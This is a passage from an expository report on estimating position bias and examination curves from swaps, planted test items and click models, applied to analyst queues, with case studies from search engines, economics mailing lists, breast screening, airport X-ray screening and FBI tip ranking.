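Screen logs are least informative about the first screenful. If 20 rows fit on the monitor, all 20 appear every time the queue is displayed, so the upper limit for each is 1. *Towards better measurement of attention and satisfaction in mobile search* describes a laboratory study that recorded gaze and the visible part of the page while people searched on phones. The time a result stayed on the screen correlated strongly with the time people spent looking at it, but people mostly looked at the top half of the screen. On a desktop monitor with many more rows, time on screen is likely to be a poorer guide to which rows an analyst reads.

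A small eye-tracking study could fill this gap. If volunteers working through mock queues looked at 60% of the rows that appeared at the depth of item 30, the agency could multiply that by the 35% of real displays in which the item reached the screen, giving a θ_30 of about 0.21. But the volunteers would know a camera was tracking their eyes and might read more carefully than on an ordinary shift, which would make the estimate too high.

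## When examination depends on more than rank

Shuffles, swaps and harvesting all assume that the chance of looking at an item depends only on its rank. If that assumption is wrong, an agency can run the experiment correctly and still get an inaccurate curve of attention by rank.

### Readers who stop early

Someone searching for a company's home page will usually click on it and leave, however good the results below it are. The cascade model describes this behaviour. The reader starts at the top, decides about each item before moving to the next, and stops at the first one worth opening. A reader reaches rank k only after rejecting everything above it, so

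θ_k = (1 − γ_1) × (1 − γ_2) × … × (1 − γ_{k−1})

where γ_j is the relevance of the item at rank j. The chance of a click is still θ_k × γ_k, but θ_k now depends on which items stand higher up.

Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested this on a major search engine. They altered the order of its results, recorded how clicks changed, and compared four explanations. In the first, rank has no effect because readers look at everything and judge each result on its merits. In the second, some readers click on rank 1 indiscriminately. In the third, attention simply declines with rank, as in the position-based model. The fourth is the cascade. The cascade explained the clicks at early ranks best, and the second and third explanations fitted poorly.

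According to Greg Linden's summary of the study, *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), the explanation in which rank has no effect was the most accurate further down the list. Craswell and colleagues suggest that people first click on anything that looks good near the top, and if nothing does, they scan all the results before choosing. If so, attention would fall over the first few ranks and then level off, as it did at Thumbtack.

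How often people click a result can depend heavily on the result above it. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, found that when people in Britain searched for "myspace", www.myspace.com had a click-through rate of 97% at rank 1 but 11% at rank 2. The rate fell by a factor of nine, compared with about two for a typical result. When www.myspace.com was second, the British site uk.myspace.com was first, and most people had no reason to look further.

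### What stopping does to a swap

Suppose the first four items have relevances of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and readers follow the cascade. In the usual order, 40% of readers reach rank 2, 28% reach rank 3 and 22% reach rank 4. If a landmark swap exchanges the first and fourth items, 90% reach rank 2, 63% reach rank 3 and 50% reach rank 4. The second item hasn't moved, but its click-through rate rises from 12% to 27%. Examination below rank 4 stays the same, because the same four items are still above.

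The swap gives a relative examination of 0.50 at rank 4, more than twice the true value for the usual order. The other designs also overestimate examination, because they too put weaker items near the top, so readers have less reason to stop.

| | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True examination, usual order | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Adjacent swaps, chained | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Landmark swaps | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
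| Full shuffle of four items | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The landmark swap also gives a better estimate, based on the item that usually sits fourth. Readers click this item on 2.24% of displays when it is in its usual place and on 10% when it moves to the top. The ratio, 0.22, is correct because the usual order leaves everything above rank 4 undisturbed and every reader starts at rank 1. But clicks on weak items are rare, so the experiment would need about 18 times as many displays for the same precision.

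Chandar and Carterette (2018), in *Estimating Clickthrough Bias in the Cascade Model*, propose estimating a separate click rate at each rank for each combination of relevant and irrelevant items above it. They simulated readers who stop early, randomized the order on 1% of searches, and used the clicks to rank ten ranking systems by quality. With their correction, the correlation between the estimated and true orders reached 0.95. With ordinary weights from swaps, it levelled off at a lower value despite more data. The correction also reached 0.95 when attention depended on rank alone, so using it unnecessarily did little harm. It relies on full shuffling and on knowing how relevant the items are. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* also describes position-based estimates as inaccurate for cascade readers, and derives its weights from a cascade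 model instead.

The strict cascade is too simple for most lists, because it allows only one click per search. In Chapelle and Zhang's version, a reader who opens an item may or may not be satisfied with it, and a reader who is not satisfied may still give up. If a_k is the chance that a reader who looks at the item at rank k opens it, s_k is the chance that it then satisfies them, and q is the chance that an unsatisfied reader continues, then

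θ_{k+1} = θ_k × q × (1 − a_k × s_k)

Chapelle and Zhang fitted this model to 58 million British search sessions, and it predicted clicks best with q at 0.9. At that value, 39% of readers would reach rank 10 if no result above it satisfied them. Using only searches where www.myspace.com appeared below rank 1, the model predicted that it would have a click-through rate of 95% at rank 1. A model based on rank and the page's appeal predicted 21%.

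Analysts seldom stop at the first useful report, since they aren't looking for a single answer, but following up a useful report takes time. In an analyst's queue, s_k could stand for the chance that following up the report at rank k uses up the rest of the shift. Analysts would then read less of the queue on days when the top reports were good. An experiment that moved the best report to rank 30 would free time at the start of the shift and make analysts appear to read further than they normally do.

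A poor result may also reduce clicks on the one below it, as it did slightly in the FairPairs trial. The cascade model predicts an increase instead.

### Readers who trust the order

People may also open an item because the system ranked it high. Rank then affects the decision to open an item even after the reader has looked at it. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, describe this with two extra numbers for each rank. The first, ε⁺_k, is the chance that a reader who looks at a relevant item at rank k opens it. The second, ε⁻_k, is the same chance for an irrelevant item. If γ now means the chance that the item really is relevant,

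P(click) = θ_k × [ε⁺_k × γ + ε⁻_k × (1 − γ)]

Vardasbi and colleagues based these numbers in their simulations on an earlier analysis of real searches, which covered only the top five ranks. They set ε⁺_1 to 0.98, and ε⁻_1 to 0.65 for trusting readers or 0.35 for more sceptical ones.

Suppose readers always look at rank 1, where they open 98% of relevant items and 65% of irrelevant ones. They look at rank 5 half the time, and when they do, they open 90% of relevant items and 20% of irrelevant ones. A swap experiment would give these results:

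| Share of swapped items that are relevant | Click-through rate at rank 1 | Click-through rate at rank 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.914 | 0.380 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.716 | 0.170 | 0.24 |

True relative examination is 0.5 in both rows. The ratio ranges from 0.15 when no items are relevant to 0.46 when all are, so no mix of relevant and irrelevant items would give the true value.

A swap therefore measures the total effect of rank on clicks, which is sometimes what an agency needs. In this example, moving a relevant report from rank 1 to rank 5 cuts its chance of being opened from 98% to 45%. But the right remedy depends on why analysts don't open it. A shorter queue would help analysts who never reach rank 5, but would do less for those who see the report in the queue and dismiss it because the model gave it a low rank.

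Ratios that differ between good and bad items, as they appeared to in the Cornell data, are a sign that the position-based model is wrong, but they don't show why. The ratio also differed in the cascade example, from 0.50 for the strongest item to 0.22 for the weakest, even though that example had no trust bias.

### Correcting for trust

Giving clicks at low ranks more weight corrects for position bias, but Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no set of weights can also correct for trust bias, except in a special case that is very unlikely in practice. In the example, two equally relevant items that always appear at ranks 1 and 5 should get the same weighted total of clicks. If both are certainly relevant, a click at rank 5 has to count 0.98 ÷ 0.45, or 2.2 times as much as a click at rank 1. If both are certainly irrelevant, it has to count 0.65 ÷ 0.10, or 6.5 times as much. An engineer who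 doesn't yet know whether the items are relevant can't choose between the two weights.

Their solution, the affine correction, subtracts the clicks that an irrelevant item would get at that rank before reweighting. The click model can be written as α_k × γ + β_k, where

α_k = θ_k × (ε⁺_k − ε⁻_k) and β_k = θ_k × ε⁻_k

Each display then contributes (c − β_k) ÷ α_k, where c is 1 if the reader clicked and 0 if not. At rank 5, α is 0.35 and β is 0.10, so a click counts as 2.57 and a display without a click counts as −0.29. Items that are relevant 80% of the time get clicks on 38% of their displays at rank 5, so their average is (0.380 − 0.10) ÷ 0.35 = 0.80, which matches their true relevance. At rank 1 they get clicks on 91.4% of displays, and the average is (0.914 − 0.65) ÷ 0.33, also 0.80. In simulations with up to 8 million clicks, ranking systems trained with this correction came closer to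 the best possible ranking than those trained with earlier corrections.

For every rank, the correction needs the chance of a click on a relevant item and the chance of a click on an irrelevant one. Vardasbi and colleagues estimate these with a form of regression-based expectation-maximization, so errors in the relevance model can carry over into the estimates. An agency could instead combine swaps with later judgements of the same reports' relevance. If it knew that the two groups in the table were 80% and 20% relevant, then α_5 would be (0.380 − 0.170) ÷ 0.60 = 0.35, and β_5 would be 0.170 − 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.10.

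Even then, the agency wouldn't know how often analysts look at rank 5. The clicks determine the product θ_5 × ε⁺_5, which is 0.45, but not either factor separately. Analysts might look half the time and open 90% of the relevant reports they see, or look 90% of the time and open half. Any θ_5 from 0.45 to 1 fits the clicks. The correction recovers relevance, which is what search engineers want, but a supervisor who wants to know what analysts looked at needs gaze recordings as well.

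### Different tasks

Readers may look further down the list for some tasks than for others. Fang and colleagues allow for this with a contextual position-based model:

P(click) = θ_k(x) × γ

Here x describes features of the search, such as the length of the query, the number of results or facts about the reader. Running a separate swap experiment for every combination of these features would quickly leave too little data for each experiment.

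Fang and colleagues adapted the AllPairs method for harvested logs instead. They replaced its fixed values for examination and average relevance with two small neural networks that take the context x as input. One network predicts examination at each rank, and the other predicts the average relevance of the items that moved between two ranks. The second network doesn't have to predict the relevance of individual documents, so its task is much easier than a full relevance model's.

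Fang and colleagues tested the model on arXiv search from May to December 2018, with 138,600 queries. They used about 61,100 of these for landmark swaps, the benchmark, and the rest for harvesting. They called queries with operators such as AND or OR complex, and all others simple. The swaps gave substantially different curves for simple and complex queries, and the harvested curves closely matched both, with narrower confidence intervals. People with simple queries looked further down the list. Fang and colleagues suggest that these people were exploring a topic, while those with complex queries were looking something up and would rewrite the query if the first few results didn't match.

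Chapelle and Zhang had explained such differences another way. Clicks fall off faster when people are looking for a particular site, which they attributed to the top result usually being excellent rather than to the kind of query itself. The arXiv data do not rule this out. In the swap half of the trial, people clicked about 1.3 times per complex query and 0.4 times per simple one, so complex queries may have had better results. If the quality of results explains the difference, the curve for each kind of query would change whenever the ranking improved.

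Fang and colleagues then gave the model more information about each search and measured how well it fitted queries it had not trained on. With all the information, it fitted them 11.6% better than the ordinary position-based model, by the score that AllPairs maximizes. The gain was 9.4% with only the query's subject category and 4.9% with only the number of results. Some of this gain may come from better predictions of relevance, because both networks receive the same inputs.

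The curve itself could be checked only in simulation, where each search had its own examination curve that depended on ten context variables. The ordinary model's estimates of relative examination were off by 48% on average, and the contextual model's by 17%. The contextual model's error had nearly stopped falling by about 5,700 queries. An agency with 200 analysts who each opened one queue a day would reach that volume in about six weeks. The agency would still need at least two scoring models that often disagreed, and its analysts may open fewer items far down a real queue than the simulated users clicked far down the ten-item lists.

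### Different readers

Some people read patiently and others look only at the top few items. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average curve of attention by rank is good enough for correcting clicks if patient and impatient readers make the same searches in the same proportions, but goes wrong if they search for different things.

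In their example, only one person ever makes a certain search. That person looks at rank 2 half the time, while readers on average look at it 40% of the time. Weighting the clicks by 1/0.4 instead of 1/0.5 makes the second result seem 25% more relevant than it is. Agencies are likely to have this problem, because analysts on different desks read about different subjects. If one desk reads its queue more thoroughly than the others, weighting by the average curve will overstate the relevance of that desk's subject.

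To measure the damage, Niu and colleagues simulated a million searches by ten groups of readers whose attention followed the (1/k)^η formula. The exponent η ranged from 0, for a group that read everything, to 2.5, for a group that looked at rank 5 less than 2% of the time. The maximum ranking score in the table is again 1.

| Curve used to correct the clicks | Ranking score | Mean squared error of estimated relevance |
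|---|---|---|
| None | 0.671 | 0.115 |
| Average of all readers | 0.677 | 0.221 |
| Each reader's own | 0.690 | 0.223 |
| Average of the readers who made that search | 0.706 | 0.059 |

Correcting with the average curve improved the ranking slightly but nearly doubled the error in relevance. Using each reader's own curve is right on average but very noisy. A click at rank 5 from the least patient group counts as 56 clicks, so a few of them can outweigh all the others. The last row is Niu and colleagues' method, which averages the curves of the people who made each search, weighted by how often they made it. It came close to the 0.713 scored by a system trained on complete human judgements, and it also did best with five or 20 groups of readers.

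All three corrections in the table used the true curves. When Niu and colleagues estimated the curves from clicks instead, correcting with the average curve gave a ranking score of 0.659, worse than no correction, while their method still scored 0.700.

Measuring a curve for every analyst would be difficult, because an analyst who opens one queue a day produces only about 250 displays a year. Suppose the opening rate is 40% at rank 1 and 4% at rank 10, so relative examination is 0.10. If the agency devoted all of one analyst's displays for a year to swapping these two ranks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.19. Pooling 20 analysts from one desk would narrow it to between 0.09 and 0.12, so measuring a curve for each desk is more realistic.

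Separate curves would also show managers differences between desks that an average hides. If one desk looks at rank 30 on 40% of displays and an equally busy desk looks there on 2%, the average is 21%. That figure is correct for the agency as a whole, but managers couldn't tell from it that the second desk misses nearly everything at that rank.

### Working with a curve that may be wrong

Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Amazon Music researchers, accept that the examination curve will contain errors and try to limit the harm. In *Generalized Position-Based Model*, they want to predict from old logs how many clicks a new ranking system would get. One of the two established methods uses only clicks on the same item at the same rank, so it needs no examination curve but has little data to work with. The other uses clicks on the item at every rank and converts between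 ranks with the curve, which reduces noise but carries over any errors in the curve.

The generalized model mixes the two. For each pair of ranks, it learns a weight for how much to rely on clicks at one rank to predict clicks at the other. The user supplies an examination curve and a guess at how wrong the curve could be at each rank, and the software chooses the weights that minimize the expected total of noise and error.

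Knyazev and colleagues tested the new method on simulated clicks over ten ranks. In one test, the supplied examination curve was too flat, at 0.37 for rank 10 when the true value was 0.29. On Yahoo data, the new method's mean squared error was less than a sixth of that of the best earlier method of mixing the two approaches, even though they had tuned the earlier method with knowledge of the right answer. When the supplied curve was exactly right, the ordinary position-based method did best. The new method also still worked well when every item had its own examination curve, so that no single curve was correct. It was weakest when there was little data and the old ranking system rarely varied its order.

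An agency could use this method to predict how a new scoring model would affect the number of reports opened, even if it didn't fully trust its curve. But the method takes the curve as an input rather than estimating it, and it needs logs from a system that randomizes its order to some extent.

### Checks on the position-based model

An experimenter can use the same swaps to test their underlying assumption that examination depends only on rank. If it does, a direct swap of ranks 1 and 4 should give the same estimate as a chain of swaps through ranks 2 and 3, apart from chance. In the cascade example, the direct swap gives 0.50 and the chain gives 0.40. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the experimenter would need about 10,000 displays for each of the four swaps. Together, these would take up most of a year's queues at the agency with 200 analysts.

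The comparison should cover every rank. In the cascade example, a full shuffle and a chain of adjacent swaps give similar estimates at rank 4 (0.38 and 0.40), though the true value is 0.22. At rank 2 their estimates differ more (0.74 and 0.60). Google's curves from these two designs matched closely throughout. This is evidence that stopping was weaker than in the example, at least in lists of three to five results.

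Next, the experimenter can calculate the ratio separately for good and bad items, classifying them by the model's scores or later expert judgements. If the ratios differ, clicks on the items between the swapped ranks help to explain why. Moving a strong item from rank 1 to rank 4 increases clicks at ranks 2 and 3 under the cascade, but leaves them unchanged under trust bias alone, because the items there have kept their ranks.

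The same data can show whether the curve differs between desks, between new and experienced analysts, or between short and long queues. Each split remains a fair randomized comparison as long as it uses facts the swap could not have changed. Queue length at the start of the shift is safe to use, but the number of reports the analyst opened is not, because the swap may have affected it. The experimenter should also choose the splits in advance, because about one in 20 comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

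Passing these checks does not prove that the curve measures attention. Suppose analysts look at rank 5 half as often as at rank 1, and are also half as willing to open a report they see there, whatever its quality. Every swap would then give a ratio of 0.25 for good and bad reports alike. Direct and chained estimates would agree, and only eye tracking would reveal that the true relative examination was 0.5.

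## Random order and planted items in expert and government work

Shoppers and search users usually lose little by skipping an item, but researchers who scan lists of new papers can miss work that matters to their own. Some of these lists appear in an order that has little to do with quality, which makes them natural experiments on how rank affects attention. Airports plant test items, so they can count misses directly.

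### Economists and the NBER's weekly email

Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015, the papers appeared roughly in the order staff finished administrative checks on them. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, argue that this order was effectively random. Signs of quality, such as a highly cited author, did not predict a paper's place. The day of submission and the length of the checks did predict it, but neither predicted citations. The employee who compiled the list had never received a request from an author about placement.

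They compared papers within the same email, using 2,110 papers from 104 emails in 2013 and 2014. Papers in first place got 39% more views and 34% more downloads than the others. Among papers from 2012 and 2013, those in first place got 31% more citations, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 69%. The differences in logarithms are 0.33 for views, 0.30 for downloads and 0.27 for citations.

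Their fullest model combines a steady decline of about 1.2% per rank with separate effects for the first, second and last places. For an email with 20 papers, it implies these views relative to rank 1:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 10 | 19 | 20 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative views | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Because quality was unrelated to rank, these ratios estimate relative examination under the position-based model. The curve is much flatter than 1/k, which gives 0.10 at rank 10. One reason is that about half the subscribers received only papers on topics they had chosen, so a paper at rank 15 on the full list might have been third on theirs. Another may be that readers of an arbitrary list have no reason to expect the best papers at the top. Analysts who trust a scoring model would expect the best items first, and may stop reading much earlier.

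The gain from first place was 48% in emails with more than 20 papers and 34% in shorter ones. It was 29% in July and August, when academics may be less busy, and 45% in other months. These differences fit the idea that people skim when short of time, but chance could explain both.

The NBER responded by randomizing the order separately for every subscriber, to be fair to authors. Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias* quotes the announcement and notes that the change could produce valuable data. Under the old system, everyone saw the same order, so two years of emails contained only 104 papers in first place. With separate randomization, one week's email has more than 23,000 orders, and every paper appears at every rank. An agency would likewise learn much more by randomizing each analyst's queue separately than by drawing one order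 a day for everyone.

### Authors who compete for first place

The arXiv website lists each day's new papers roughly in order of submission. In the early 2000s the list closed at 16:00 US eastern time, and the next paper to arrive would usually head the following day's list. Many authors timed their submissions to take advantage of this. In astrophysics, five times as many papers arrived in the first ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour.

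Haque and Ginsparg (2009) used submission time to separate the effect of rank from the effect of this competition. They assumed that astrophysicists who submitted in the first ten minutes after the deadline were aiming for the top, and that those who submitted more than 30 minutes after it were not. For two fields of particle physics, they counted the first 20 minutes as early. Their astrophysics data covered 23,165 papers in 777 daily lists from 2002 to 2004. Of the astrophysics papers in first place, 510 came from the early group and 147 had landed there by chance.

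The table shows how far the median paper in first place exceeded the median paper lower down.

| Field | Citations, all first-place papers | Citations, first by chance | Downloads, all first-place papers | Downloads, first by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| Particle theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| Particle phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

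Authors who aimed for the top tended to have better papers, so a simple comparison of ranks would exaggerate the effect of rank. In astrophysics, early submissions had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for the others. Papers in astrophysics that were first by chance still had about half of the citation advantage.

The median paper lower on the list got about two-thirds as many downloads as the median paper listed first by chance. Some of these downloads must have come from people who found the paper elsewhere, so the difference among people reading the list was probably larger. An agency could face similar competition if the people who submit reports learn what moves a report up the queue.

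Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that papers near the end of the two particle physics lists also got more readers and citations than those in the middle. In phenomenology, papers in last place had a median of 12 citations, compared with 6 for those in the middle. This may be partly because just under 20% of web readers in these fields used a page that displayed the list in reverse, so they saw the last paper first. An agency whose software lets analysts re-sort the queue should record the order shown on each analyst's screen as well as the order the model produced.

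Without a record of rank, it is hard to separate the effect of attention from that of quality. Sharma and Desai (2026) studied 37,173 astronomy papers and found that those submitted at weekends had lower median citations. The gap was 12% to 26% in five of six journals, and not statistically significant in the sixth. All weekend submissions appear in Monday's list, which is longer than usual, so each paper may get less attention. But weekend papers may also differ from others, and Sharma and Desai could not reconstruct where each paper had appeared. They suggest comparing weekend papers with those submitted late on Friday, which share the same Monday list. A difference in citations between those two groups would suggest that the papers themselves differ.

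### Shuffling a list that an algorithm had sorted

New Economics Papers (NEP) is a free service that emails economists about new research in their subfields. An algorithm sorts the papers by predicted popularity, then a volunteer editor selects the relevant ones and usually adjusts the order. Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018), in *Being in the Right Place*, shuffled about a third of these alerts over five months without telling subscribers. The experiment covered 530 alerts in 29 subfields, with an average of 12.5 papers per alert. Readers made 35,004 downloads from 9,364 internet addresses.

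| | Usual order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the top paper, compared with the average paper | +57% | +42% |
| Downloads of the last paper, compared with the average paper | +9% | +23% |

The paper listed first kept most of its advantage when the order was random, so most of that advantage came from rank rather than quality. Mean relative examination in the shuffled alerts was about 0.70 (1 ÷ 1.42), slightly higher than for the article recommendations in Sowiport and JabRef.

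Readers were somewhat more likely to download any given paper from a shuffled alert. Harris and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the unusual order and looked through the list more carefully. Demsyn-Jones feared this reaction at Thumbtack. The evidence is limited, though, because this analysis included only people who downloaded at least one paper from the alert.

The download times also showed how people moved through the list. When someone downloaded several papers from one alert, they worked straight down the list 67% of the time and straight up it 3% to 6% of the time. In the remaining cases they changed direction. Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2021) conclude in the published version that people mostly go down the list and then back up, and become less willing to select papers as they go. The cascade model doesn't allow for people going back up. An agency could check its existing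 logs for this pattern by looking at the order in which analysts open reports.

Because the last item gets extra attention, the chance that an analyst examines a given rank can also depend on the length of the queue. Rank 20 is the end of a 20-item queue but the middle of a 40-item one. If queues vary in length, an agency should estimate attention to the last place separately. In a queue of 200 reports, few analysts may reach the end, so the effect could disappear.

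None of these studies involved intelligence analysts. The NEP experiment comes closest, because its readers were specialists and software had sorted the list. But economists can ignore an alert without consequences and don't have to account for the papers they skip.

### When people must read every item

In England's breast screening programme, two experts independently examine every woman's mammograms. A large trial tested whether they should work through each batch in opposite orders. If experts became less attentive towards the end of a batch, the two would then be least attentive on different women's mammograms. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes how the trial randomly assigned batches at 44 centres to be examined in the same order or opposite orders. Reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection in short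 sessions.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, also used the trial's data to study longer sessions. They had records for 1,069,566 women and 360 experts. The cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The experts' average time per case fell from 74 seconds at the start to 55 seconds by the 200th case.

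They did become less willing to call women back for further tests. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, mainly because there were fewer false alarms. When two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, both recalled fewer women as the session went on, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the drop.

If someone treated a recall like a click, the position-based model would give a relative examination of 3.24 ÷ 4.66, or 0.70, at the 200th case. The true value is 1, because the experts examined every case. Rank, or at least time spent working, changed their decisions but not which cases they examined. An analyst's opening rate could decline further down the queue for the same reason.

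The result also suggests that long sessions don't necessarily make specialists miss more, at least when they must record a decision on every item and can choose their own breaks.

### Planted threats in baggage X-rays

Real bombs and guns are so rare in airport baggage that counting how many screeners find would say little about their skill. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which works as follows:

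1. The software picks a small share of passengers' bags at random.
2. It adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of the bag.
3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
4. The software says whether the threat was fictional and records a hit or a miss. After a hit, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

The US Transportation Security Administration uses the method both to measure screeners and to keep them alert. According to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), airport security directors must check the results every month. Screeners who fall below a secret monthly target for the percentage of images identified must take remedial training. GAO (2016) also found gaps in the national database, because software problems had stopped some airports from uploading their results.

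*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the method's accuracy. It covers 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat image to 2.9% of bags.

They first measured how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, by splitting each screener's results into two random halves and checking how closely the halves agreed. About 125 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images, and 0.9 took 481. The number of images needed rose over the four years, as hit rates approached the maximum and screeners' scores bunched together. Hit rates may have risen because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the stored images.

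Buser and colleagues then compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

However, hit rates were higher for planted images than in covert tests. An earlier study that they cite found that about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. A screener who finds 90% of planted images therefore wouldn't necessarily find 90% of real threats. As early as 2000, Monichetti and Snyder planned to compare screeners' performance on fictional and real threats in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, a plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

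### Planting reports at random ranks

Bags reach the screener one at a time, so a miss usually means the screener looked at the image and failed to recognise the threat. In an analyst's queue, a miss could also mean the analyst never reached the report. Planting the same kind of report at different ranks would measure how rank affects misses.

Suppose an agency writes test reports that any analyst should open, and software inserts them at ranks chosen at random. The results might look like this:

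| Rank | Planted reports | Opened | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 380 | 20 (5%) |
| 10 | 400 | 240 | 160 (40%) |
| 30 | 400 | 80 | 320 (80%) |

Swaps would give the ratios (0.63 at rank 10 and 0.21 at rank 30) between these opening rates, but not the number of important reports analysts had missed, because nobody knows which unopened real reports were important. The agency does know which planted reports are important, so it can count 320 misses out of 400 at rank 30. The 95% confidence interval for the opening rate at that rank is 16% to 24%.

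Planted reports can also determine the absolute probability of examination almost exactly. Under the position-based model, θ_1 × γ is 0.95 at rank 1. Neither factor can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.95. At rank 30, θ_30 is 0.20 ÷ γ, which is between 0.20 and 0.21, apart from sampling error. This calculation fails if analysts are less willing to open a report because it is ranked low, but the miss rate is still correct for the planted reports.

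The agency could also plant clearly unimportant reports. The rate at which analysts open them at rank k is β_k in the affine correction for trust bias. Subtracting β_k from the rate for the planted important reports at the same rank gives α_k. The agency would get both values without a statistical model of relevance.

The example needs 1,200 planted reports. If 200 analysts each open one queue a day and the software adds a report to one queue in ten, planting them all takes about 12 weeks. The agency would need far more planted reports to score individual analysts, but it can measure the average curve without scoring them.

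Each planted report moves the real ones below it down by only one rank. The larger problem is that analysts may start work on something fictional. The software should label a planted report as fictional as soon as an analyst opens it, as airport systems do when a screener spots a planted image, and remove unopened ones at the end of the shift.

The planted reports also have to be realistic. If their titles stand out, analysts will notice them during a quick scroll, and the agency will underestimate how many real reports analysts miss. Old reports that later proved important might make better tests than invented ones, provided analysts don't remember them.

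Planting can also change the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear, and one purpose of threat image projection is to counteract this by making threats appear more often. Analysts who know that any queue may contain a test could read further down than they otherwise would. This might be good for security, but the resulting curve would not show how they read before the tests began. Planting fewer reports should reduce the effect, but the experiment would take longer.

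A covert test covers more of the system than a planted image does, because a real object has to pass through the whole checkpoint. An agency could similarly submit a test report through the normal channels and let the scoring model rank it. This would measure the model and the analysts together, whereas inserting a report at a chosen rank measures only the analysts. If the model put the report at rank 150 and nobody opened it, the test would count as a miss even though no analyst had made a mistake.

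### Random checks on low-scoring cases

A model can also fail by giving important cases low scores. Tax authorities can check for this by auditing a random sample of returns as well as those their risk model selects, and customs services can do the same with shipments. In legal discovery, where the parties to a lawsuit exchange relevant documents, lawyers can read a random sample of the documents their software ranked too low for review.

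Suppose 10,000 reports a month score too low to enter an agency's queue. Reviewers read 500 of them, chosen at random, and find five that analysts should have seen. That is 1% of the sample, so the best estimate is that the model excludes about 100 important reports a month. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 230.

This estimates what the ranking misses, but it does not show how far down a queue analysts normally look, because the reviewers read every report in the sample. The agency also cannot simply add the sampled reports to the bottom of the ordinary queue, because analysts might leave most of them unread, and the model would then appear to miss less than it does.

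If random checks find many important reports among those with low scores, the agency needs a better model or a lower cut-off. But a lower cut-off won't help if analysts miss most of the reports planted at rank 30, because they won't read most of the items it adds.

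## Designing the experiment for an analyst queue

A swap experiment is useful only where a machine orders the list and people can leave part of it unread. Public documents show that several agencies have machine-ordered or machine-filtered material, but they contain much less about how far down the list analysts read.

### Agencies that rank what comes in

The clearest public case is the FBI's tip line. According to an undated Department of Justice inventory of AI uses, an algorithm scores the tips in the FBI's Threat Intake Processing System, and the "highest priority tips are first in the queue for human review". The department's 2023 inventory describes the score as the predicted probability that a tip has "lead value", meaning that it will result in a referral to a partner agency or an entry in Guardian, the FBI's threat-tracking system, or that it contains a threat to life. The model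 learned from reviewers' past handling of complaints. It also screens social media posts directed at the FBI, and only those above a set score reach the system for review.

The FBI still uses the ranking. In May 2026 its director, Kash Patel, wrote that every tip receives a lead value so that the most threatening calls surface for examiners (*Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

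Jacqueline Maguire, who headed the FBI's science and technology branch, said that "we continue to have a human assess every tip", according to MeriTalk's *FBI Keys on AI-Enhanced Capabilities for Law Enforcement*. The tip line was then receiving four to five thousand calls and emails a day. If her description holds, the probability of examination is 1 at every rank for calls and emails. Reordering the queue cannot change the probability for social media posts below the threshold, which is 0.

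A score can still affect how carefully people review a tip. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes a 2019 email in which an FBI computer specialist expected the algorithm to save staff from "multiple reviews on junk tips". The specialist also warned about two tips that the new workflow would have closed, and said there would "undoubtedly be cases like this" once it went live. The FBI redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how serious the errors were. But the email suggests that a low score could mean fewer reviews, even if every tip gets at least one.

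Other American systems sort without ranking. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a language model since May 2025 to summarize each web tip and recommend a category for it. Analysts can get to urgent categories sooner, but the entry mentions no ranked score. An experiment there would randomize the category label or the order within a category. The border agency's tool, described in the department's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, passes possible threats to an officer or analyst for manual review.

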